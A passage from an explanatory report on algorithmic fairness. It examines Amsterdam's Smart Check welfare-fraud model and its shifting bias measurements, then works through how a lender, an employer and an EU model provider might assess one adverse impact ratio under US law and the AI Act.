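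Most of this research has the same weakness as the lending interviews. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) acknowledges that its volunteers may care about fairness more than most of their colleagues and may exaggerate what they do about it. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025) reports interviews with engineers who build recommender systems at large technology companies, but not with those companies' legal or fairness teams, who may well have made some of the decisions.

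### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam provides a rare chance to compare an organisation's intentions with its model's results. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, an algorithm to choose which welfare applications to investigate. It later gave journalists the code and ran their tests on its own data, because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records. The journalists' main accounts are Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and an article republished as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

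The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It scored applications on 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged those above a cut-off of 0.56. The inputs did not include sex or nationality. Investigators could ask a flagged applicant for bank records or visit their home. More than half of the city's investigations of applications found nothing wrong. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher success rate and no bias against vulnerable groups.

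Amsterdam chose to measure fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The table compares this metric with three others, using Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch nationals | Other nationals | Other ÷ Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% | 1.53 |
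| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants (the city's metric) | 13.7% | 17.7% | 1.29 |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% | 1.70 |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | 0.84 |

By the city's metric, the model was 29% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality. Among people whose applications were in order, those without Dutch nationality were 70% more likely to be flagged. The figures imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants in these data needed no investigation, compared with 40% of the others. So even if the city had equalised its metric, people whose applications were in order would still have been more likely to be flagged if they did not have Dutch nationality. By the last measure, the model looked harsher on Dutch nationals.

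The first model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city's caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. Few organisations measure the bias of the human process they want to replace, and if Amsterdam had not done so, it would not have known that its existing process was biased too.

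The city then reweighted the training data. It gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to others among past cases that had merited investigation, and did the reverse among cases that had not. This almost eliminated the gap between the two groups on the city's metric. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, as did a gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct.

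In 2023 Amsterdam tested the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had returned in the other direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others. It also led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation.

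The city gives a more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam. It reports that the model seemed to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Any claim about which was better is weaker because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there were no human decisions on the same applications to compare it with.

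The city may have been right that the bias result was inconclusive. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the gap would be 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. If it wrongly flagged 30% and 36.6%, the gap would be 2.8 standard errors. The same 22% relative difference can therefore be weak or fairly strong evidence, depending on how often the model wrongly flagged applicants.

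The excess investigations more likely happened because the cut-off was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. The city could have raised the cut-off, but that would not have explained why the bias changed direction.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project because the city could not be sure of preventing unintended discrimination. The council agreed the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

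No test on 1,600 applications could have given the city certainty. It would have been more useful for the city to state how much disparity it would tolerate, using the caseworkers' results as a benchmark. Instead, Amsterdam returned to its existing process, which its own analysis had found to be biased. Before the pilot, the *Researchworthiness* entry in the city's Algorithm Register had stated that the model treated groups more equally than that process on almost every sensitive characteristic.

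Some objections were to the project itself, so a better threshold would not have answered them. In March 2022, the Participation Council, which represented benefit recipients, called for an end to the project. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone's personal data was disproportionate. Its advice led the city to remove some inputs, including age, but the city continued the project.

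Dutch public bodies have had more guidance since June 2026, when the standards body NEN published a practical guideline on profiling algorithms, according to TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026).

### One ratio in three settings

Suppose three organisations each find an adverse impact ratio of 0.72. The first is the hypothetical lender, now making unsecured consumer loans in the United States. The second is a US employer that uses an online test to decide whom to interview. The test passes 780 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 560 of 1,000 in group B. The third is an EU provider that builds the lender's credit-scoring model and sells it to banks. Each can choose from the same candidate models, including W, which is as accurate as the current model but has a ratio of 0.79.

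Each organisation should begin by identifying the decision it is making and the harm that decision can cause. Wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals are both serious for the lender and the provider's customers. The employer's main concern is overlooking capable people.

Next they need to know which law applies. The lender no longer faces disparate impact claims from the CFPB, but private plaintiffs and state attorneys general may still bring them. The employer faces Title VII, under which 0.72 is evidence of discrimination but not in itself a breach. The provider must meet the AI Act's high-risk duties from 2 December 2027, and the ban on indirect discrimination already applies to the banks that buy its model.

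They should choose a metric only after that. The lender needs selection rates, because a court would look at those first, and approval rates among people who would repay. The employer should give selection rates more weight if its records of good performance come from managers' opinions. The provider must write down its metric and tolerance before testing, probably with little help from regulators. Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) argue that official guidance in Europe and the United States mostly fails to explain which kind of fairness should prevail in a conflict, yet is strict about any flaw. If the provider chooses equal opportunity with a tolerance of five percentage points, the current model fails, because it approves 90% of repayers in group A and 80% in group B.

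The choice of comparison group can change the result. The lender should count everyone who applied, check that its staff did not steer people towards one kind of loan, and then look at similar loans separately. If the employer's test is in dispute, the comparison must include everyone who took it. The provider has to guess who will apply to its customers, and the ratio will differ from bank to bank, so it should publish results for several likely mixes of applicants.

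The original gap, between approval rates of 78% and 56%, would reach two standard errors with about 37 applicants in each group, so sample size is not a problem there. Sample size matters more for smaller groups, such as older women in B, where an organisation may have to combine several months of data.

All three then need a justification. The lender can compare repayment rates for borrowers in A and B who scored just above the cut-off. If those in B repay more often, the score overstates B's risk. The employer needs evidence that people who do well on the test do well in the job. The Justice Department would accept a looser connection, but a private plaintiff could ask a court to apply the traditional standard. The provider has to explain why its metric and tolerance suit a credit decision.

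An organisation with a good justification still needs to consider alternatives. W earns the lender the same profit, so there is little business reason to keep the current model. The lender should record a reason for the switch that does not depend on ethnic origin, such as that rent payments are evidence of reliability. The employer can't use a lower cut-off for B, and it should choose its version of the test before anyone takes it, because discarding the results afterwards could lead to a lawsuit like the one in *Ricci*.

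W approves 87.5% of repayers in A and 83.3% in B. That 4.2-point gap is within the provider's five-point tolerance, but with 2,000 applicants the upper limit of a 95% test is 7.3 points, so the provider can't yet be confident that the true gap is below five. If the gap stayed the same, it would need nearly 29,000 applicants to bring that limit down to five. The provider could collect more data, look for a better model, or tell the banks that the result is uncertain.

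| | US lender | US employer | EU provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine | Approvals by estimated race, repayment near the cut-off, and W | Pass rates, the link between the test and the job, and W | Bias in the data, results for each group, and W |
| Document | The models it tried and why it rejected any of them | Evidence for the test and the reason for any change | The metric, tolerance, results and remaining risks |
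| Decide | Whether to replace its model with W | Which version to use, before anyone takes it | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and what to tell the banks |
| Main legal reason | Possible private and state claims | Possible Title VII claims | AI Act duties from December 2027 |

A named executive should sign the decision, but the organisation should agree how much loss of accuracy it will tolerate before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, the executive can call any loss too large, as some lenders do. If the lender's executive rejects W, the file should record the reason and the expected cost. The employer needs its own sign-off even if a vendor built the test, because a rejected candidate can sue the employer.

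Before launch, they should also set a date for the first review. Amsterdam's corrected model looked fair on old applications but favoured different groups in the pilot. The lender must wait months to learn who defaults, but it can recalculate its approval ratio after the first few hundred applications. The employer can do the same after its first round of hiring. The provider needs results from the banks, so it should agree in the sales contract how often they will report totals for each group. All three should repeat the checks whenever they retrain the model or the mix of applicants changes.
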